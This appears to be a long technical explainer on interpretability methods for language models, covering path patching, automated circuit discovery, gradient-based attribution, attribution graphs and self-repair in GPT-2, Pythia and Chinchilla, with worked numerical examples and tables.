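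A head can also have opposite effects along different paths. For example, heads 0.1 and 3.0 help through the S-Inhibition heads' values but appear to do harm through their keys. A total effect adds these effects together.

*The Same But Different* (2024), which applies path patching to models trained in different languages, points out that the method on its own only identifies important heads. It doesn't show what a head does with the information it receives. Wang and colleagues established the Name Movers' role with separate tests. In one, they found that the more a Name Mover attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

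If the first step of a backward trace misses a head, later steps won't test the components that feed it. Patching in activations from the ABC prompts noises one route in a clean run, so the trace can easily miss routes that duplicate one another.

### Mediation and amplification

Suppose component A affects the output and a later component B reads from A. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two possibilities. In mediation, A affects the output only through B. In amplification, A also writes directly to the output, and B boosts or partly cancels what A has written.

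Let A be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the mediation circuit, B is 3A and the output is B. In the amplification circuit, B is 2A and the output is A + B. Both circuits output 3 in the clean run.

| Noised in the clean run | Fall in output, mediation | Fall in output, amplification |
|---|---|---|
| all of A's output | 3 | 3 |
| all of B's output | 3 | 2 |
| only the route from A to the output | 0 | 1 |
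| only the route from A to B | 3 | 2 |

Heimersheim and Nanda say that the two structures look identical when an experimenter patches whole components. The effect of B differs in this example, but that isn't enough to tell them apart, because a circuit with a second, unnoticed mediator that contributes 1 would also give 3 for A and 2 for B. Patching the direct path from A to the output does distinguish them, because only amplification has that path.

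This works only if B stays fixed while the experimenter patches that route. If B is an MLP layer, the original algorithm recomputes it, so the "direct" route from A to the output has an effect of 3 in both circuits. To separate a head's own effect from an MLP's amplification of it, the experimenter has to freeze the MLPs as well.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, propose detecting mediation by patching pairs of sites instead. They restore site u in a corrupted run, then restore u and a later site v together, and define

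edge weight = effect of restoring u and v − effect of restoring u

The weight measures what restoring v adds once u is clean, so it is 0 when v is a perfect mediator. In the mediation circuit, restoring A raises the output by 3 and already gives B its clean value, so restoring B as well adds nothing. If A and B were unconnected and contributed 1 and 3, the weight would be 3. These toy circuits suggest that a large positive weight is not a sign that v mediates part of u's effect, although the paper interprets it that way. A better test would restore A while holding B at its corrupted value. In the mediation circuit, A's effect would then fall from 3 to 0.

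Patching pairs also takes many runs. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri used 120 residual-stream sites in GPT-2 small, which form 7,140 ordered pairs. They screened the pairs by how strongly the two sites' individual patch effects correlate across prompts, and patched only a sample. They also used a separate score to measure how much one site influences another's activation. The average score was 0.373 for pairs chosen by correlation, 0.305 for pairs chosen by partial correlation, 0.122 for random pairs, and 0.102 for low-ranked pairs. The screening seems to find sites that influence each other, but the results for mediation were more variable.

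### Noising and denoising a path

Wang and colleagues noised their paths, but the same algorithm can denoise them. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and gives the receivers the values they would take if the sender alone were clean. The choice between noising and denoising matters as much for paths as for components, as the connections in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit illustrate.

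The choice of corrupted prompt also matters for the route from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers' queries. With ABC prompts, noising this route in a clean run sends the Name Movers' attention to the wrong name, but denoising it should do almost nothing, because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary". Restoring the route should help in the swapped-name prompt, since "Mary" does appear there.

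### Testing a set of whole paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) generalises the method from a single connection to any set of paths from the input to the output. The experimenter states which paths matter, feeds the original input to those paths and a different input to the rest, and checks whether the output stays the same.

Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, with a separate copy of the input x for each path, it computes

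output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four copies are equal, this is the ordinary network. Changing only x₃ corrupts what f₁ receives from f₀ and leaves everything else unchanged.

For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the original input is 1, and the different input is 0. The ordinary output is (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting x₃ to 0 gives (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 4, so this path has an effect of 8. Setting both x₃ and x₁ to 0, which corrupts f₀ everywhere, gives 2, so f₀ has a total effect of 10.

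Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by comparing its error with the error from corrupting every path:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the "unimportant" paths corrupted) / (average change with all paths corrupted)

In the example, corrupting every path takes the output from 12 to 0. The hypothesis that f₁ doesn't use f₀ therefore explains 1 − 8/12, or 33%. The score can fall below zero if the hypothesis does worse than corrupting every path.

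Unlike the original algorithm, this version treats a route through an MLP as a separate path rather than as part of the connection between two heads, so the experimenter has to decide whether to include it. The drawback is that the number of paths doubles with every layer that writes to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 24 such layers (12 attention and 12 MLP), so it has about 17 million paths before anyone separates the heads or positions. In practice, researchers have to group them.

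Path patching revealed gaps in the standard explanation of how induction heads continue A B … A with B. In this explanation, the head's query comes from the current token A, its key comes from an earlier head that marks which token came before B, and its value comes from B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this in a small transformer with two attention layers, no MLPs and two induction heads. On their scale, 0% is as bad as corrupting every path through the two induction heads, and 100% means matching the original model's loss on every token.

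| Input to the induction heads | Standard account | Revised account |
|---|---|---|
| value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| key | about 53% | 55.8% |
| all three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

For the queries and values, the revised account adds routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, so an induction head can read a token through those heads as well as directly. This helped a lot. For the keys, the revised account also adds routes through the other first-layer heads but excludes tokens earlier than the one before B. This barely helped, which suggests that those earlier tokens matter too. The standard account is right about the main routes, but they account for less than a third of the heads' effect on this measure. The measure is strict because it counts any change in a token's loss against the hypothesis, even an improvement.

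### Searching edge by edge

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of judgement, and a model has many possible connections. In GPT-2 small, each head can send information to the query, key and value of every head in a later layer, which makes 28,512 connections between heads alone.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. As summarised in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It patches each connection, or edge, and removes the edge if the metric changes by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and tests the edges that lead into it. The remaining edges form the circuit.

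ACDC keeps removed edges corrupted as it searches, so each removal changes the background for later tests. Suppose A and B feed an OR gate, C. ACDC tests the edge from A first, finds no effect because B is still clean, and removes it. When it then tests the edge from B, A is already corrupted, so C turns off and ACDC keeps the edge. Noising one edge at a time in a clean run would have found neither edge. ACDC finds only one, and the order of the tests determines which.

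ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand, though according to the paper, the method doesn't fully automate patching. It is also slow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each edge needs additional runs of the model, which becomes impractical in large networks.

Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with the kind of gradient estimate that Marks and colleagues used for single sites, adapted to edges:

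estimated effect = (change in the sender's output) · (slope of the metric at the receiver's input)

Suppose corrupting a sender changes its output by (−1, −2). If the slope at one receiver is (0.5, 0.25), the estimated effect on the logit difference is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If the slope at another is (0.4, −0.2), the estimate is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver, so two forward passes and one backward pass provide everything needed to score every edge. (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* counts only one forward pass, which is enough if the comparison is with an activation of zero instead of a second prompt.)

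Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that this estimate identified circuits better than ACDC and was much faster. They were surprised, because the estimate approximates the measurement ACDC makes. They judged success by agreement with circuits people had found by hand, so the result doesn't show that the estimated effects are more accurate than the measured ones. They recommend using the estimate to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

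Some methods avoid gradients too. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) argues that existing methods can be slow or inaccurate and may need a metric with non-zero gradients. Its method calculates how much each component contributes to later ones, layer by layer, and prunes the small contributions.

### When direct and indirect effects cancel

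Gradient estimates can miss important components, especially when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied this problem for estimates of whole components' effects. Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, too many to patch one by one, so they recommend estimating all the effects and then patching the highest-ranked components to check them. This catches components that the estimate ranks too high, but not those it ranks too low, because they are never patched.

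Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, it is −9.9, and the estimated total is 0.1. The estimated total is then a tenth of its true value, and the component drops down the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues propose a remedy called GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer each time. It then sums the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, 10. Blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.1. The result is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1. It matches the true effect exactly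 only by coincidence, but it is ten times the original estimate, which makes the component much harder to miss.

To check whether cancellation caused the errors, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that the indirect effect cancels much of the direct one. On a prompt about cities and countries, they calculated this ratio for the three neurons in Pythia-12B that the basic estimate had missed most badly and GradDrop had recovered. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two are consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between different indirect routes.

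GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the computation. GradDrop matters less when researchers average over many prompts, because a component whose effects cancel on one prompt often has a measurable effect on another. It also matters less for edges, because scoring them individually already separates many of the opposing routes.

Saturation can also make gradient estimates too small, for example when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly after changing a query or key, and use the gradient only for the computation after that. In Pythia-12B, this recovered many of the queries and keys that the basic estimate had missed.

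These estimates were tested mainly against noising. On IOI prompts, the improved method was noticeably worse at predicting denoising effects, and no satisfactory explanation was found. A ranking from gradients at the clean activations is therefore a safer guide to noising effects than to denoising effects.

### Attribution graphs

More recent work tries to map all the direct effects on one prompt at once. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) inserted trained modules into GPT-2 small that made the MLPs and the copying done by attention heads linear. This made it possible to calculate effects along these routes exactly, and the paper applied the method to IOI and other tasks.

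*Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, applies a related idea to an 18-layer language model. It replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features that are mostly inactive on any given prompt. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of several later ones. The method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a library for making these graphs, describes the edges as the direct effects of features, input tokens and error nodes on other features and the output logits. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

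These direct effects resemble the shares in direct logit attribution, except that the target can be a later feature instead of a logit. To calculate them, *Circuit Tracing* fixes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt, according to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method. This makes every interaction between features linear.

Suppose a feature at "Mary" has an activation of 2, and a head at the final position gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.6. If the head turns each unit it copies into 0.5 units of input to a later feature, the edge between the two features has a weight of 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Corrupting the S-Inhibition heads might lower the attention weight to 0.2, which would reduce the edge weight to 0.2. But the graph treats the attention weight as fixed, so it can show that the model copied "Mary" and still omit the heads that caused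 it to attend to that position.

The S-Inhibition heads act mainly through the Name Movers' queries, so an attribution graph that holds attention patterns fixed would miss most of their effect. Path patching to those queries finds it easily. A graph with fixed attention could omit the most important step in tasks where the main difficulty is choosing which tokens to attend to.

Using a transcoder also means that the replacement model may compute its answer differently from the original. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, another summary, reports that with the largest transcoder, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Error nodes can represent the missing activation in a particular graph, but they don't explain it.

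An experimenter can check an attribution graph with the circuit-tracer library by setting a feature to any value and seeing how the model's output changes. If suppressing a feature lowers the logit it supports in the graph, that is evidence for the route between them. If the experimenter lets the model recompute attention during the intervention, a large disagreement with the graph can also reveal that changes in attention matter. A correct prediction about the output doesn't confirm every edge along the route, since different routes could produce the same change.

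Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method.

One extension deals with the missing attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through pairs of features and add this information to the graphs. The approach follows from the way heads compute attention scores. If the query is the sum q₁ + q₂ and the key is the sum k₁ + k₂, then

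query · key = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

Each term pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. In the IOI example, a term could pair the S-Inhibition heads' position signal with position information at the first "John". But a large term doesn't guarantee much attention, because softmax normalizes each position's score against the scores of all the others.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, a method that looks for the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend from one token to another and traces them back to the components that wrote them. It is therefore well suited to finding heads like the S-Inhibition heads, which mainly direct attention. ACC++ needs only one forward pass, with no patching and no replacement model. But a single forward pass doesn't show how later components would respond if one of those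 signals were removed, so measuring the signal's total effect still requires an intervention.

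## Self-repair by later components

Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers of the IOI circuit at once to check whether they had missed any other heads that copy the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%. These heads have the largest helpful direct effects in the model, but GPT-2 small could do the task almost as well without them because later components changed their own outputs.

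Under self-repair of this kind, a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect. A noising experiment measures the total effect, so it can miss a component that contributes a lot to the output in a normal run.

### After the Name Movers are gone

Wang and colleagues replaced the Name Movers' outputs with their averages over ABC sentences, then used path patching to remeasure every other head's direct effect. Heads that had pushed slightly towards "Mary" were now the main contributors. The Negative Name Movers pushed less strongly against "Mary", and one of them, head 10.7, began to push towards it.

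Some of the helpful heads were S-Inhibition heads, which already had a role in the circuit. Wang and colleagues labelled eight others Backup Name Movers because their direct effects after the ablation exceeded a 2% threshold, which they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

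The threshold selects heads that have a sizeable effect after the ablation, whether or not that effect has grown. The ablation can't have changed the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7. They read the same residual stream as 9.6 and 9.9, which are in the same layer, and the third Name Mover is in a later layer, layer 10. "Backup" is therefore a misleading name for at least 9.0 and 9.7.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla

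McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model and on a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla with 32 layers, and 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt gives an athlete's name, and the model has to supply the sport.

One study compared each attention and MLP layer's direct effect on the model's top prediction with the total effect of resample-ablating that layer. It used 15 replacement prompts because the total effect varied a lot between them.

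McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation also removes information that later layers use. Instead, the total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts. The two measures correlated only weakly except in the late layers, which have few layers after them to respond.

To find what offset the loss, they ablated one attention layer and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. In their illustrative examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more after an earlier attention layer was ablated, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top prediction, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

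Across all prompts, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. On average, compensation was incomplete for every attention layer after layer 13.

In this model, self-repair was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from MLPs that suppressed the top prediction less after the ablation, so the later layers took over little of the ablated layer's function. Attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier.

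### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

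Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and replacing its output with an unrelated one removes that contribution but lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If effects are measured as decreases in the logit, this is the direct effect minus the total effect, or the indirect effect with its sign reversed.

The definition combines repair with any harm the ablation does to later components. If later components restore 0.3 but also lose 0.3 because they relied on the head's output, the measured self-repair is 0. A low value is therefore weak evidence that nothing compensated, especially for a head that supplies information to later components.

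Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. Each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for most comparisons they averaged over the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed repair, but on average ablating them still caused a small but noticeable loss.

The amount of repair varied widely from token to token. Ablating the same head in Pythia-410M could produce almost no repair on one token and more than full repair on another, so that the correct logit rose. Head 20.14 in that model often had a substantial direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Ablating single heads didn't give cleaner results than ablating layers, though Rushing and Nanda had thought it might. The 70% figure from Chinchilla is therefore a poor basis for correcting the measured effect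 of a particular head.

### Repair through the normalisation

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so no attention or MLP layer comes after these heads, and only the final normalisation could be responsible.

Let S be its divisor in the ordinary run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. If no later component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

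change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation reduces the divisor so that S/S′ = 1.02. Then

change in logit = 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27

Every other component's output is unchanged, but the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5 because the smaller divisor scales up the rest of the logit.

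Most of this rescaling cancels when the metric is a logit difference. For the IOI task's average logit difference of about 3.55, the same ratio and direct effect produce a drop of about 0.44.

A head that strongly predicts the right token tends to write in a similar direction to the other components, so removing its output usually shortens the final vector and shrinks the divisor. An unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the length. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping to predict the correct token.

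Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, and attributed the remaining repair to the normalisation. For each token, they divided this remainder by the head's original direct effect and limited the result to between 0% and 100%. They then averaged over the selected tokens.

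This makes 30% a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper elsewhere describes it as a share of the self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1, total repair is 0.6 and the normalisation supplies 0.3, the normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair. The capping also obscures how repair varies across tokens. An average of 30% could mean moderate repair on every token, or complete repair on 30% of tokens and none on the others. Rushing and Nanda regard the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

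### Neurons that stop erasing

An MLP that erases part of a head's output in the normal run has less to erase once the head is ablated, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

One experiment tested for erasure in the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M by ablating head 10.11, which comes just before that layer. On the tokens where the layer repaired the most, the neuron with the largest share of the repair usually had a negative direct effect on the correct token in the normal run and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always helped the correct token, so measuring only its total output would have hidden the erasure.

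A few neurons can have a large effect on self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron compensated for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But picking the largest of thousands of changes after the fact exaggerates how concentrated the repair is. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed by small amounts that mostly cancelled out, and Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the changes in the top few neurons can add up to more than the layer's total response.

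The neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the selected tokens. An experimenter therefore can't prevent this kind of repair by finding a few erasing neurons once and freezing them in every later experiment.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also suppress a token less when an earlier component is ablated. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7, one of the two Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's logit.

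In the IOI task, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which appears in the prompt, so head 10.7 suppresses that prediction. Ablating the Name Movers weakens the prediction, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a companion post, reports that head 11.10, the other Negative Name Mover, also performs copy suppression, but to a lesser extent.

McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression improves the model's calibration, meaning its probabilities more closely match how often it is right. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that the Negative Name Movers reduce confident mistakes. The head therefore has a use in the intact model that is unrelated to repairing damage.

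*Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head* reports that copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's impact in GPT-2 small and 39% of self-repair in one narrow task. The first figure measures how well the account fits that head's behaviour, not how much self-repair it explains. Other mechanisms supply most of the repair in that task.

The behaviour extends beyond names. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study, examined heads that help a model state a known fact when the prompt contradicts it, and found that they do so through general copy suppression.

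### Adding up the mechanisms

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides self-repair into weaker copy suppression, larger contributions from the remaining components, and the final normalisation.

| | Before ablation | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Copy-suppression head | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Remaining components | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| Normalisation | | | +0.2 |
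| Net change in the answer's lead | | | −0.6 |

The ablated head contributed 2.0, the answer's lead over its competitor falls by 0.6, and the repair is 1.4.

When the researchers set ten heads of GPT-2 XL to zero, the repair was 0.97 logits, and the remaining components supplied 0.51 of that. With twenty or more heads ablated, the remaining components supplied at least twice as much repair as the weakening of copy suppression did. Copy suppression alone therefore can't account for self-repair in that model. But a remaining component counts as contributing more even if its contribution only becomes less negative, so the 0.51 may include MLP neurons that stop erasing as well as heads that take over.

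The same study found repair after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision. The targeted heads were still active but contributed less, so repair doesn't require setting a component to zero. However, the experiment used a poorly calibrated quantiser to cause damage.

These results give a more precise accounting of self-repair, but they come from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and don't show how much repair takes place in current models. Garg and Beck (2026) tested recent models with up to 32 billion parameters in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, but they studied recovery from damaged prompts, which they treat as distinct from repair after an internal ablation.

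### Which backup heads respond to the Name Movers

A true backup should matter more once the component it backs up is gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for all eight Backup Name Movers by comparing each head's noising effect in the intact model with its effect when the three Name Movers were already ablated. The difference between the two effects is the cross-interaction between the head and the Name Movers. The table includes head 10.7 for comparison.

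| Head | Intact model | Name Movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| 10.7 (Negative Name Mover) | −1.25 | 0.27 | +1.52 |

Of the four heads that behave most like Name Movers, three (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect with or without the Name Movers. The backup heads that respond strongly are 10.2, which copies both names, and 11.2, which normally favours "John". Head 10.7 changes more than all eight backup heads combined, so in this experiment the end of suppression contributed more to self-repair than the backup heads did.

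This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured direct effects after a mean ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects and took their replacement activations from individual ABC prompts. A head could write more strongly towards "Mary" after the ablation without having a larger total effect, if later components offset the increase. But the result undermines the usual description of heads 10.1 and 10.10 as spare Name Movers, and it shows that similar behaviour isn't enough to identify a backup.

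Copy suppression also doesn't fully explain head 10.7. If the head just had nothing left to suppress, its effect would rise to zero. Instead the effect becomes positive, which means the head now lowers the logit for "John" more than the logit for "Mary". This could still be copy suppression if other components promote "John" after the Name Movers are corrupted, but the figures don't establish that.

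### Why self-repair happens

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout was the cause of self-repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could reward a model for developing backups. But Chinchilla 7B, which Google DeepMind trained without dropout, also shows self-repair. Dropout therefore isn't necessary, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Spare capacity looks wasteful in a model trained without dropout, because its components are never ablated in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues speculate, but haven't tested, that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favor robustness as dropout does.

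Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation that doesn't need dedicated backups. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream acts as a rough prediction, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to copy a name. The earliest one copies it and produces a signal that the copying is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name instead.

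There is some evidence for this. The Backup Name Movers began to copy names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. Some heads also respond to their own output. Adding three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium to that head's input lowered its direct effect, as we would expect if the output signals that the task is complete.

However, the transplanted residual stream shows only that the backup heads can copy names. It omits everything written in the layers between, so it doesn't show that the Name Movers' output normally suppresses those heads. The lack of response from heads 10.1 and 10.10 is evidence against such suppression. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that strengthen in response to their own output, and no sign of repair for previous-token and induction heads. The hypothesis may apply only to tasks that many heads can perform.

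Self-repair could also be an artefact of ablation, which puts the model into states unlike those it encountered in training. Repair through normalisation fits this explanation well, since it results from a change in a vector's length. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) emphasises that zero and mean ablation shift an activation by different amounts, in some cases beyond its natural range. Two experiments meant to remove the same component may therefore produce different responses in the model.

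A recent control experiment suggests that the size of the disturbance isn't the whole explanation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablating blocks in an image model with artificial disturbances of the same size, at the same positions, that were unrelated to what the block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not the size of the disturbance. MambaVision isn't a language model, so this is only indirect evidence about attention heads in GPT-2 or Pythia.

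Mechanisms that already operate in the intact model can explain much of the measured repair. Copy suppression and erasure weaken when they have less to act on, and normalisation rescales whatever it receives. Redundancy and iterative inference are needed only to explain repair by components that actively add more after an ablation, and the available measurements don't cleanly separate this repair from the rest.

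### Noising understates repaired components

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair does limited damage to circuit discovery, where the task is to decide which components belong in the circuit. Importance varies enormously between components and repair is usually partial, so a component ten times as important as the rest will still stand out after losing 70% of its effect.

This argument fails for the Name Movers, since head 9.6 looks harmful under noising. It may also fail for components near the cut-off, because the amount of repair varies so much between components.

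Denoising can reveal these heads if the corrupted run lacks the mechanism that would offset their effect. Restoring head 9.9 in an ABC run promotes "Mary" as a prediction, although the name isn't in the prompt. Copy suppression acts only on tokens that have already appeared, so it should not suppress "Mary" here. In the clean run, "Mary" is in the prompt and copy suppression is active, so corrupting the head also removes the suppression it had triggered.

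Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Head 10.7 can respond to heads in layer 9 but not to those in its own layer. For the copying heads in layer 9 (9.0, 9.6 and 9.9), the noising effect is 89% to 144% lower than the denoising effect. For those in layer 10 (10.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10), it is 43% to 77% lower. Other components in layer 10 can also respond to layer 9, so the pattern doesn't prove that head 10.7 is responsible.

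Self-repair can also affect denoising. The swapped-name prompt contains "Mary", so copy suppression can offset the effect of restoring a Name Mover.

Ablating components together can reveal that they compensate for one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where the metric is the average logit of valid year endings minus that of invalid ones. Ablating the layer 1 MLP alone lowered this metric by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so each MLP has a larger effect when the other can't compensate for its loss.

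Ablating components as a group exposes the effect hidden by self-repair only if the group includes the components that compensate. Noising the three Name Movers one at a time lowers the logit difference by amounts that sum to 0.20, and when Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, it fell by about 0.18. The two experiments used different replacement values, but the comparison suggests that grouping the Name Movers exposes little of the hidden effect, because most of the compensation comes from outside the group.

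## Patching many components at once to test a circuit

A circuit is a claim about a set of components, so testing the circuit means patching many components together. Their joint effect can be much larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and we can't tell which from the scores for single components.

### Cross-interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide the effect of noising two components, A and B, into three terms:

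joint noising effect = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction also equals the change in A's noising effect once the experimenter has already noised B, and the change in B's effect once A is noised. In terms of the model's outputs,

cross-interaction = Y(A noised) + Y(B noised) − Y(both noised) − Y(neither noised)

| Gate | Neither noised | A noised | B noised | Both noised | Effect of A | Effect of B | Joint effect | Cross-interaction |
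|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If components A and B form an AND gate, noising A alone removes the output, so noising B as well has no further effect. In an OR gate, noising one component has an effect only if the other is noised too.

These signs are opposite to those of the single-component interaction term, which was +1 for the AND-like product and −1 for the OR-like capped sum, because the two quantities subtract in opposite orders. The interaction term is a component's effect on a clean background minus its effect on a corrupted one, while the cross-interaction is its effect when the other component is corrupted minus its effect when the other component is clean.

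In the IOI circuit, all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head have negative cross-interactions, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. We would expect this if the S-Inhibition heads pass on information from the earlier heads.

Two components can have a positive cross-interaction without backing each other up. The cross-interaction is also positive for all eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover. Corrupting head 8.6 changes the noising effect of head 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62, so 10.7 does about half as much harm, probably because it has less to suppress once the Name Movers attend less to "Mary". Measuring pairs therefore distinguishes induction heads from Negative Name Movers, while the single-component interaction term is positive for both.

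Cross-interactions can also correct an existing account of a circuit. The original study of the greater-than task described the early MLPs of GPT-2 small as a chain in which most rely on the ones before. The layer 0 MLP does have negative cross-interactions with each of the next three. But the layer 2 MLP has positive ones with the MLPs in layers 1 and 3, which suggests that their functions partly overlap.

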